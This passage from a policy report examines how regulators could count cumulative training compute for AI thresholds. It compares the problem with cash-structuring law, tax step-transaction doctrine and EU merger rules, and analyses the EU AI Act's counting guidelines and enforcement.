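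How easily a developer can count the compute behind purchased data depends on whose model generated it. Cursor's contractor ran Cursor's own model, so Cursor could multiply the number of tokens by 2N without seeing the contractor's machines. A company that buys text generated by someone else's closed model can't do this calculation because it doesn't know the model's size. The compute involved can be substantial. In a joint article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate that generating phi-4's synthetic data with GPT-4o, a stronger model, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining phi-4. The practical solution is to count contracted rollouts in full and ask developers to declare purchased data separately.

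### Some FLOP add more capability than others

Adding these items together counts a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of pretraining. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that this can badly understate what a model can do. They compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had additional training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. They estimate that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for further pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

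That comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the value of training compute. The 10% is a best guess, and OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was based on GPT-4o. The o1-high model also reasons for longer before it answers, so some of the gain comes from compute used after training.

The article's other example avoids the doubt about the base model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024 during 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining. Under a rule that recorded only total compute, this improvement would appear only as a 20% increase.

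Giving reinforcement learning a higher weight in the sum would not fix this, because no single weight would work. In INTELLECT-2, the same kind of training barely improved a model that had already had a lot of it. The value of a FLOP also depends on the strength of the base model, the tasks chosen and the quality of the scorer. Epoch AI and its co-authors, as well as Heim and Koessler, would rather use compute as a first filter. That fits the example above, where the important question is whether a model at 0.95 or 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP gets examined at all.

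### Records that connect the two sides

To count rollouts, an inspector has to establish that an inference fleet in one place generated them for a training cluster in another. Looking at the hardware is not enough, because the same fleet can also do other work. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one fleet that generates rollouts, runs tests and serves paying customers, and Fireworks AI says that Composer 2's rollouts shared chips with production traffic. Erben and colleagues say that current logs of chip use can't separate two jobs running on the same chip.

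The weight updates are a better clue. A model that only serves customers may keep the same weights for weeks, while a rollout fleet receives new ones after every training step, perhaps several times an hour. Each version can have a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. INTELLECT-2's training cluster published a checksum for every checkpoint, and the inference machines compared it with that of their own copy. Matching checksums in both sites' records would show that they had used the same sequence of models. INTELLECT-2's servers kept only the last five checkpoints, but a list of checksums is small enough to keep for years.

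Rollouts can carry similar labels. *Motif 3* describes marking each one with the version of the weights that generated it and the training step that may use it, and Cursor stores groups of rollouts with their version numbers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, describes a fuller design in which permanent identifiers connect each inference request to its reward and to the training update that used it. Developers want these records to find faults and restart failed jobs, so requiring them would mostly mean that companies keep what they already produce.

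An inspector would need token counts from both the training cluster and the inference provider. The cluster's log counts the tokens used in weight updates but may leave out discarded rollouts. The provider's log covers everything the model generated but may not distinguish rollouts from customer requests unless each request is labeled. In the example, the cluster's log should show 2.5 trillion tokens and the provider's 10 trillion. The inspector could then ask the developer to account for the other 7.5 trillion and rerun a sample of them through the stored weights, as INTELLECT-2's validators did, to confirm which model produced them.

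## How banking and tax law treat deliberately divided transactions

People divided cash deposits, share transfers and company takeovers to stay below a limit or pay less tax long before anyone limited training compute. The legal responses differ mainly in what an authority must prove before it can treat the pieces as one transaction.

### The $10,000 cash report

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a single day to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The Treasury set this threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

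A customer with $18,000 could avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000, so the Treasury added an aggregation rule in 1987. The current version, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its domestic branches. It adds up cash in and cash out separately, so depositing $6,000 and withdrawing $6,000 on the same day requires no report.

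The bank doesn't need to know why the customer divided the money. But the rule covers only one bank and one day, so it does not combine $9,000 on Monday with $9,000 on Tuesday, or two deposits at different banks.

The words "by or for" also leave unclear whether separate companies with one owner count as one person. FinCEN (2012) issued guidance on this after an earlier ruling about a man who owned three incorporated businesses and used one business's account to pay the other two's expenses. Banks normally treat separately incorporated businesses as separate persons, but add their cash together if they don't operate independently. A compute rule needs a similar provision for developers that train through subsidiaries.

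The rule for other businesses that receive large cash payments is a closer parallel to staged training, because it covers cash instalments on a single purchase. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), if the first instalment is $10,000 or less, the seller adds up the payments it receives within a year of that instalment and files a report once they exceed $10,000. A dealer who sells a car for three monthly instalments of $8,000 has to report after the second. The payments are connected because they are for the same car, much as the stages of a training effort are connected because they lead to the same final weights.

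### Structuring and suspicious activity below the limit

Congress dealt with the remaining gaps in 1986 by making it illegal to structure cash transactions to evade the report. FinCEN (2025) explains that the offence covers any amount, any number of days and any number of banks. The transactions need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

Banks also have to look for structuring. They must file a suspicious activity report on transactions totalling at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the cash report. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other regulators clarified that a series of transactions at or near $10,000 does not require such a report without some further sign of evasion.

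The same caution makes sense for compute. A developer that reports 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP may have planned its training around the limit or may have run out of money. The figure is also an estimate, while a bank can count cash exactly.

### Ratzlaf v. United States

In the best-known structuring case, *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court recounts that Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino in October 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. Staff told him they would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check, which a bank issues and guarantees, for the full amount. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks.

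Banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500 each at several banks and used the checks to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks, he and his wife tried to buy one check each. When staff told them this would require a report, the couple cancelled. Each bank could add up the cash it handled, but none knew about the checks Ratzlaf bought elsewhere.

The trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to get around it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. At the time, the criminal penalty applied only to someone "willfully violating" the ban. The majority held that this required proof that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

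Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority in *Ratzlaf*, argued that dividing cash is not obviously wrong. She imagined a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or might want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. She also gave examples of legal splitting. An 1862 law charged a two-cent duty on bank checks of $20 or more, and the court saw no fraud in paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks. When the case was decided, donors could give someone $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day without exceeding the reporting limit for either year.

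Justice Blackmun argued in his dissent that anyone who splits up cash transactions to avoid a report knows that the government regulates large cash payments. He didn't consider it innocent to divide tens of thousands of dollars to keep information from the government. Nearly all the appeals courts that had considered the question agreed with him.

Congress sided with the dissent later in 1994. It gave structuring its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully" (reproduced in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but not that they knew structuring was a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

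This dispute would matter less for a developer that had to report its own training. Blackmun pointed out that the question arose because the bank had to file the report while the customer evaded it. When the party evading the report is also the one required to file it, knowing about the duty means knowing that it is illegal to ignore it. The dispute would matter again if a cloud company had to report its customers' training.

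Proving why a developer split its training would still be difficult. Ratzlaf admitted that he had divided the cash to avoid the reports, but a developer could point to hardware failures, a limited budget or a shortage of chips, and often that explanation would be true.

### The cost of reporting every large sum

Automatic reporting rules led financial institutions to file about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO. Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal, though some agencies also searched copies in their own systems. Nearly all the agencies with direct access to the reports still considered them important for investigations.

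Inflation explains part of the volume of reports. If the reporting threshold had risen with prices since 1972, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and the number of reports would have been at least 90% lower in every year since 2014. A fixed compute threshold similarly covers more training runs as training budgets grow.

Adding transactions together creates more work for banks, which may not know the person handing over the cash, especially if that person is not a customer. One large bank told GAO that it records the person's details for transactions of $500 or more, in case further transactions that day take the total above $10,000. Most of this information never goes into a report. Three other large banks interpreted the same rule differently and collected no such details below $10,000.

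Adding too many transactions together can also make a report less useful. One large bank described reports that named more than 750 parties, and some investigators told GAO that large reports may combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. A compute total for an entire company can likewise combine unrelated work and make individual training efforts harder to trace.

Exemptions have helped less than Congress hoped. Banks may exempt some regular business customers from reporting, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that using an exemption takes more time and creates more legal risk than filing the report. An exemption for routine engineering might fail for the same reason if a developer had to justify every interruption in a training run.

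Pressure to raise the limit has grown. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a wider reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes that did not change the reporting limits. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) objected to the omission in June.

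Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the committee in September that his department was working on higher limits and might consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. The limit was still $10,000 then. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes another proposal from November that covers only checks on the owners of corporate customers.

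### Seizures from lawful businesses

Punishing structuring caused more serious harm, though to fewer people. The government can take structured money through civil forfeiture, a legal action against property that doesn't require a criminal conviction. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf*, the forfeiture law never required proof that the owner acted willfully.

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used its power to seize money in structuring cases mainly against people whose income was legal. The money was legal in 91% of the 278 investigations the auditors sampled, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. In 231 cases, the auditors also found no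 violation of tax law. The IRS seized $17.3 million in those cases, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017).

The owners' businesses included restaurants, jewellery shops, petrol stations and scrap metal dealers. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, the audit found that the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", cases in which investigators could seize property more quickly. A series of deposits below $10,000 is easy to find in bank records, while building a case against a drug trafficker takes far longer.

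The IRS restricted these seizures in 2014 and changed its policies again in 2016. Money Laundering News (2017) describes the RESPECT Act, a bill proposing legal limits, and Congress included such limits in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. Structuring legally earned money is still an offence, but the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal another crime. The agency must also try to notify the owners within 30 days, and they can request a prompt court hearing.

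### Proving intent or adding up automatically

American cash-reporting law automatically adds transactions together where a bank can easily see them, and otherwise relies on the customer's intent. Automatic addition can make a bank file an unnecessary form when a restaurant deposits $12,000 in takings, but the restaurant keeps its money. A mistake about intent can do more harm, because a restaurant wrongly accused of structuring (splitting deposits to avoid the form) could lose its savings.

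An automatic rule for compute is therefore easier to defend when crossing the threshold only triggers a notification or a closer examination. Under a treaty that banned all training above the limit, adding up unrelated jobs by mistake could stop legitimate work, so the developer would need a way to challenge the total before the ban applied.

The number of cases is a weaker objection to automatically adding up compute than to adding up cash. Banks file about 17 million cash reports a year, while even Kumar and Manning's highest forecast is that a few hundred models in total will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Regulators can therefore add up pieces over more than a day and across more than one site. Fine-tuning is an exception because there are so many modified models.

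An intent rule would still be useful for arrangements that nobody foresaw when writing the automatic rule. But the narrower the automatic rule, the more often a regulator has to investigate motives. In banking, for example, the automatic rule doesn't cover cash divided between two days. A compute rule that covered every stage and site would leave far fewer cases to investigate.

### How tax courts combine several steps

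Tax courts can combine separate steps without setting a time limit or proving a crime. Their approach goes back to *Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 US Supreme Court case. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another company. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a new company, had the shares transferred to it and dissolved it six days after creating it, which passed the shares to her. She then sold them and claimed the lower tax that applied to corporate reorganisations.

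Each step followed the wording of the law. The court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but it disregarded the new company because the company had no business purpose and existed only to pass the shares to Gregory. She therefore owed tax as if she had received a dividend.

Later courts developed the step-transaction doctrine, under which they can treat several formally separate steps as one transaction. They use three tests:

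- **Binding commitment:** when the party took the first step, it had a legal obligation to take the later ones.
- **End result:** the steps were parts of a single plan, made at the outset, to reach a particular result.
- **Mutual interdependence:** the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones.

The binding commitment test is the narrowest. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a telephone company offered its shareholders about 57% of a subsidiary's shares in 1961 and the rest in 1963. Treating the two offers as one would have reduced the shareholders' tax, but the Supreme Court refused to do so because the company had no binding commitment in 1961 to make the second offer.

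The end result test requires a court to find that the party intended all the steps from the start. Unlike in the structuring offence, the reason for dividing them does not matter. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the owners of several McDonald's restaurants exchanged their businesses for McDonald's shares and sold most of the shares within a year. The Tax Court treated the sale as separate because it found that the owners had not planned it when they made the exchange.

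### The two-year rule for European mergers

Under EU law, companies must notify the European Commission of a merger or takeover before completing it if their turnover is high enough. The main test is met when the companies' combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have an EU turnover above €250 million. When a company sells only part of its business, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side. Companies could therefore avoid review by dividing a large sale into smaller ones.

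Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation prevents companies from avoiding review by splitting an acquisition. It treats deals between the same parties within two years as a single deal made on the date of the last one. Suppose a very large company buys a division with an EU turnover of €150 million, then buys another of the same size from the same seller 15 months later. Each division falls below the €250 million threshold, but together they reach €300 million, so the second purchase makes both subject to review.

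The Commission does not have to show that the companies planned the deals together or wanted to avoid a review. The rule is easy to apply, but it does not combine purchases by unrelated buyers or purchases more than two years apart.

### One training effort in three jobs

Suppose a developer trains the example model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in three consecutive jobs. Each job uses about 0.67 × 10^25 FLOP and takes 19 days on 10,000 H100s. The table shows whether each rule, adapted to compute, would combine the jobs into a total above 10^25 FLOP. In the first case, the developer plans all three jobs and saves unfinished checkpoints between them. In the second, it also plans all three but finishes and sells a model after each job. In the third, it decides on each further job only after selling the previous model.

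| Rule | Planned, unfinished checkpoints | Planned, a product each time | Each continuation decided later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day total | No | No | No |
| Structuring offence | Only if meant to avoid the limit | Only if meant to avoid the limit | Unlikely |
| Binding commitment | Only if legally obliged to run all three | Only if legally obliged to run all three | No |
| End result | Yes | Yes | No |
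| Mutual interdependence | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Two-year window | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A one-day window is far too short for adding up training compute. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 290,000 H100s to pass 10^25 FLOP in a day.

The binding commitment test would rarely apply either. A developer that owns its chips can cancel the next job at any time. One that rents them may have a contract for all 58 days, but that contract would normally require it to pay for the chips, not to keep training a particular model.

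To apply the end result test, an inspector could look at budgets, data purchases and training settings. If the first job covers only a third of a cosine learning-rate schedule, the developer probably planned the rest. A warmup-stable-decay schedule gives less evidence of such a plan because it has no fixed length.

The result of the mutual interdependence test depends on whether the first checkpoint is useful without further training. An unfinished checkpoint would be worth much less to the developer if training stopped there, but a model that customers pay for has value even if no more training follows. An authority using this test could therefore miss a large training effort that produces a usable model at every stage.

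The third case shows why tests based on a plan fit compute thresholds poorly. A tax court looks at the plan because it has to decide what a taxpayer really did. A compute threshold is meant to identify models that may be dangerous, and the final model received the same 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training whether or not the developer planned it. Only the two-year rule combines the jobs in all three cases.

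Waiting for a two-year window to expire would also make the earlier training job less valuable. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, so if two equal jobs ran two years apart, the first would add as little as a ninth to the value of the second.

A rule copied directly from merger law would have other weaknesses. It would combine only training by the same parties, so it would not add Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 to Cursor's later training of Composer 2. It would also stop counting compute after two years, even though a model keeps what it learned before then. There is little reason for that cutoff, except that old records may be hard to find. Adding up the compute of a model and all its ancestors avoids both problems.

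The merger rule does help determine when a duty begins. In the example, the total passes 10^25 FLOP halfway through the second job. The developer would have to notify the regulator during that job, or before it starts if the law requires advance notice, even though the first job triggered no duty.

### Where the comparison with cash fails

Ratzlaf's eight checks paid off $76,000, just as one large check would have, because amounts of cash add up exactly. FLOP also add up exactly, but the capability they produce may not. The comparison with cash therefore works well for consecutive training stages, which lose little by being divided, but less well for merged models. A rule that automatically adds up compute could put a merged model above the threshold even if it is no better than a model trained in a single run below it.

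Thousands of models can also build on the same checkpoint, unlike a dollar, which belongs to only one deposit. A compute total for a company or country therefore has to count the training of each shared checkpoint only once, as with merged models.

Cash reporting depends on a third party, the bank, which counts the money, has its own duty to report it and risks a penalty if it doesn't. A developer that trains on its own chips may be the only party that knows what training it did. For rented chips, a cloud company can take the bank's role, but it may see only how long the chips ran and not which model they trained.

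Training runs are also divided far more often than bank deposits. Most customers with $18,000 in cash have no practical reason to make two deposits, so a bank may reasonably wonder why someone did. But every large training run stops and restarts because hardware fails, so a regulator that treated interruptions as evidence of structuring would suspect every large developer. Even in banking, the IRS mostly caught people with legal incomes when it looked for divided deposits.

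## The EU AI Act's rule on cumulative training compute

The EU AI Act automatically adds up the compute used to develop a model, so nobody has to prove why a developer split the training. The rule works well when one company does all the training, but it leaves a gap when a second company continues it.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Since August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is a company or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. Most of the duties concern documentation and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

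A model belongs to this stricter class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish during training, so under Article 51(2) a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

Under Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, cumulative compute includes the compute used for all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add detailed counting rules in an annex. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's download page still offered the July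 2025 edition in late August 2026.

The European Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run begins. A provider that expects to pass the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. One that expects to stay below it should keep monitoring its compute throughout development and notify the Commission if that forecast changes.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute. This could help with a merged model, whose compute may grow faster than its abilities. The Commission considers benchmark results and how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider must supply the evidence, and it must fulfil its duties until the Commission decides.

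The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. But the Commission must first learn about the model and assess it individually, while the presumption applies as soon as cumulative training compute passes the threshold.

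### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It treats the large pretraining run as the model's start, and any later development by the provider, or by someone the provider pays, as part of the same model. A pause between stages, a new calendar year or a product launch does not restart the count.

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft from April, set out a narrower approach in which a developer that used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify its own model would have created a distinct model. The final guidelines treat all such work as development of the same model.

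A training run across several data centres has one compute total, because the location of the chips makes no difference. If several organisations develop a model together, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider. For a project like Covenant-72B, the provider would probably be the team that designed and directed the run.

Compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data are not publicly accessible. This includes compute spent on discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines don't mention rollouts, but rollouts are also non-public text that a model generates for training. On that reading, the earlier reinforcement-learning example counts as 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, including discarded rollouts.

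The total also includes the compute used to train any weights that the developer merged into the model or used as its starting point, such as an existing checkpoint.

The guidelines exclude:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the developers something
- training the parent model in distillation
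- training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers
- recalculating intermediate values to save memory

The last item can be large. Some developers save memory by discarding results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N FLOP per token to the usual 6N, an increase of one third. A developer who estimates compute from chip use may have to subtract this extra compute.

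The exclusion for reward models covers training them but doesn't mention running them. The general rule suggests counting the compute used to run them, since their scores help improve the main model. In the reinforcement-learning example, counting that compute for a large reward model that read every rollout would raise the total to 1.75 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Distillation

Distillation shows how much an exclusion can remove. Suppose the example model, with 200 billion active parameters and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, generates 5 trillion tokens of private text for a student model with 20 billion parameters. The student's total is:

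generating the text: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

training the student: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The student model's counted training compute is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 2.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

There are good reasons to leave out the teacher's training compute. One teacher can serve many students, and a student's developer may not know how much compute a closed model used. A teacher on the EU market also has to meet the systemic-risk duties itself. However, testing the teacher doesn't show what the student can do or how its developer has changed it. The rule that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for distilled models would cover this student automatically. Under the guidelines, the Commission would have to designate the student for it to be covered, even if it were nearly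 as capable as its teacher.

### An error margin of 30%

Providers may use any method of estimating compute, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission allows this margin because some estimates come before training has finished. A reported total of 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore represent a true total of up to about 1.24 × 10^25.

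A provider's estimate has to reflect its best judgement, so it cannot use the margin to pick the lowest figure in the range. But the margin makes the threshold less exact for a developer whose plans come close to it. The guidelines let a provider estimate compute either from the hardware or from the model's size and data. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and take their geometric mean. If the two methods gave 0.9 and 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, the result would be 1.06 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

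### A merger of four branches

Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and makes four copies. It trains each copy on a different subject with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, then averages their weights. The totals are:

each branch: (6 + 2) × 10^24 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

merged model: (6 + 4 × 2) × 10^24 = 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The merged model is above the threshold, although each branch is below it. Merging two branches would give exactly 10^25, which is not greater than the threshold, so a third is needed to exceed it. With all four merged, the total stays above the threshold even with the 30% margin, since the lowest acceptable estimate would be about 1.08 × 10^25.

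The base counts only once, as in the earlier Branch-Train-MiX total. The guidelines do not explain how to treat a shared base, but Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend this method.

A company that plans from the start to merge separately trained branches has to notify the Commission when it makes that plan. If it trains the branches first and decides to merge them later, the two-week notification period begins when it knows that the merged model will pass the threshold.

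The rule is less clear if the company sells the four branches separately. Each branch took at most 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. But the guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so the Commission could argue that the total is already 1.4 × 10^25. Counting each branch separately seems more natural, because the compute used to train a medical branch doesn't improve a legal one.

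### When another firm modifies the model

The count becomes less complete when a different company continues the training. The European Commission did not want everyone who fine-tunes a model to take on a provider's duties, so it treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification changes the model significantly. As a rough guide, a change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

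If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the cut-off is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The Commission chose 10^23 because it generally regards models above that level as general-purpose if they can generate language.

Composer 2 would easily pass this test, since Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the base model. Cursor would therefore be the provider of a new model and would have to include Moonshot's compute in its total. By the earlier estimates, that total is between 1.2 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

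Suppose one company trains a model with 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains it further with 0.1 × 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the second company added only about 11% of the original compute, so it does not become a provider. The first company remains responsible for its own model, which is below the threshold. Section 3.2 of the guidelines has a special systemic-risk rule for companies that modify models, but it applies only when the original model is already in the systemic-risk class. Neither company therefore has to notify the Commission.

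The European Commission's April draft would have closed this gap by giving the modifier systemic-risk duties if the combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or should have known, how much compute the original model had used. The Commission's reason was that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks. That reason still applies, but the final version omits the rule. The table compares the draft and final versions, with compute in units of 10^25 FLOP, and assumes that the modifier knows how much compute the original model used.

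| Original | Added by another firm | Total | Duties for the modifier in the April draft | Duties for the modifier in the July guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.00 | 0.35 | 2.35 | Yes | No |
| 2.00 | 0.70 | 2.70 | Yes | Yes |

The third row differs because the draft set a fixed cut-off of about 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP for original models with systemic risk. The final rule uses a share of the original model's compute because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. The omission matters less in this case because the original provider has already had to assess its model's risks.

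For the case in the first row, the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification changed the model significantly, because the one-third figure is only indicative. It could also designate the model. Either way, it would first have to find out about the model, which nobody was required to report.

If the second company cannot find or estimate the original model's compute, the cut-off in the first row falls from about 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The company would then become a provider, but would have no reliable figure for the original's compute to add to its own.

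A similar problem arises if four outside firms train the four branches in the merger example. A firm becomes a provider only if it adds more than a third of the base model's compute, and each of these firms adds exactly a third, so none qualifies. Yet the final model's training used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The guidelines leave open whether the branches' training counts as part of the merging company's modification, and therefore whether that company becomes the final model's provider.

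### Where the external study would count differently

The test that Erben and colleagues apply to rollouts, whether the compute updates the weights or depends on the model's current state, is narrower than the Commission's, which asks whether the compute improved the model's capabilities. The results often agree:

| Compute | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All stages of weight updates | Count | Count |
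| Self-play and other data tied to the model's current state | Count if not public | Count |
| Reusable synthetic data that is not public | Count | Exclude |
| Synthetic data that is public | Exclude | Exclude if reusable |
| Training a separate teacher model | Exclude | Exclude |
| Failed experiments | Exclude | Exclude |
| Models merged by averaging | Count | Count, with a shared base once |
| Mixture of experts built from existing models | Count all | Count the largest model only |

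Whether a model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold can depend on whether the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data counts. If generating private data took 25% as much compute as pretraining, as estimated for phi-4, a model with 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining would reach 1.06 × 10^25 under the guidelines. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate the data, partly because an auditor can't easily tell which model generated a text, so the total would stay at 0.85 × 10^25.

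The Commission had less freedom to exclude synthetic data, because recital 111 names synthetic data generation. Its distinction between public and private data is also easier to apply than a test of whether the data would be useful for another model, because an inspector can check whether a dataset is public without having to judge its usefulness. However, publishing a dataset does not change how much a model learns from it. The Commission excludes public synthetic data on practical grounds, because public synthetic text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

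The largest difference in the table concerns mixtures of experts. If the company in the merger example combined its four branches as experts in one model instead of averaging them, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest branch, at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, plus any joint training afterwards. The guidelines would count at least 1.4 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues reason that such a model mostly reuses abilities its parts already had. They admit their approach could hide compute and suggest changing it if developers exploit it.

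Erben and colleagues would also raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They want it to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they expected 10^25 to include too many older ones. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the regulator's workload was uncertain. A limit of 10^26 would exclude the example model and the four-branch merger even if their training were not split. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

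### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise providers during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require corrective measures, including a model's withdrawal from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

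Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this extension to a model's whole life. Since later work by the same provider belongs to the same model, a new version built on an old base appears to get the extension too.

In late August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. It was reviewing their replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests concern safety and security measures and do not mean the companies broke the law. They also do not show whether the Commission has begun checking anyone's compute total.

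In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that a Commission official described the planned approach as a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

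Compute totals are hard to check because providers calculate their own. The Commission can request the number of parameters and tokens for one estimate, and the number of chips and training hours for another, then compare the two. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a false report, and using electricity consumption for a third estimate. A provider that supplied consistent false figures could still pass these checks. Detecting that would require access to the hardware or information from someone else, such as a cloud company or a whistleblower.

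They also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could reveal an ancestor model that the provider left out of the count, but it would also flag distilled models, and providers may lawfully exclude the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. The Commission would have to ask how the provider made the model to distinguish the two cases.

For models with several developers, the most useful record is often of the compute used to train the original model. Providers normally have to document this figure and give it to the Commission on request, but the Act exempts providers of free and open-source models unless those models have systemic risk. An open model just below 10^25 FLOP can therefore lack an official compute figure, which companies building on it may need to calculate their own totals.

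## American frontier laws and compute budgets for a whole developer

American frontier laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, and then sort developers by revenue. Some proposals go further and would regulate the developer as a whole, so it would gain less by splitting up its training.

### One federal order and three state laws

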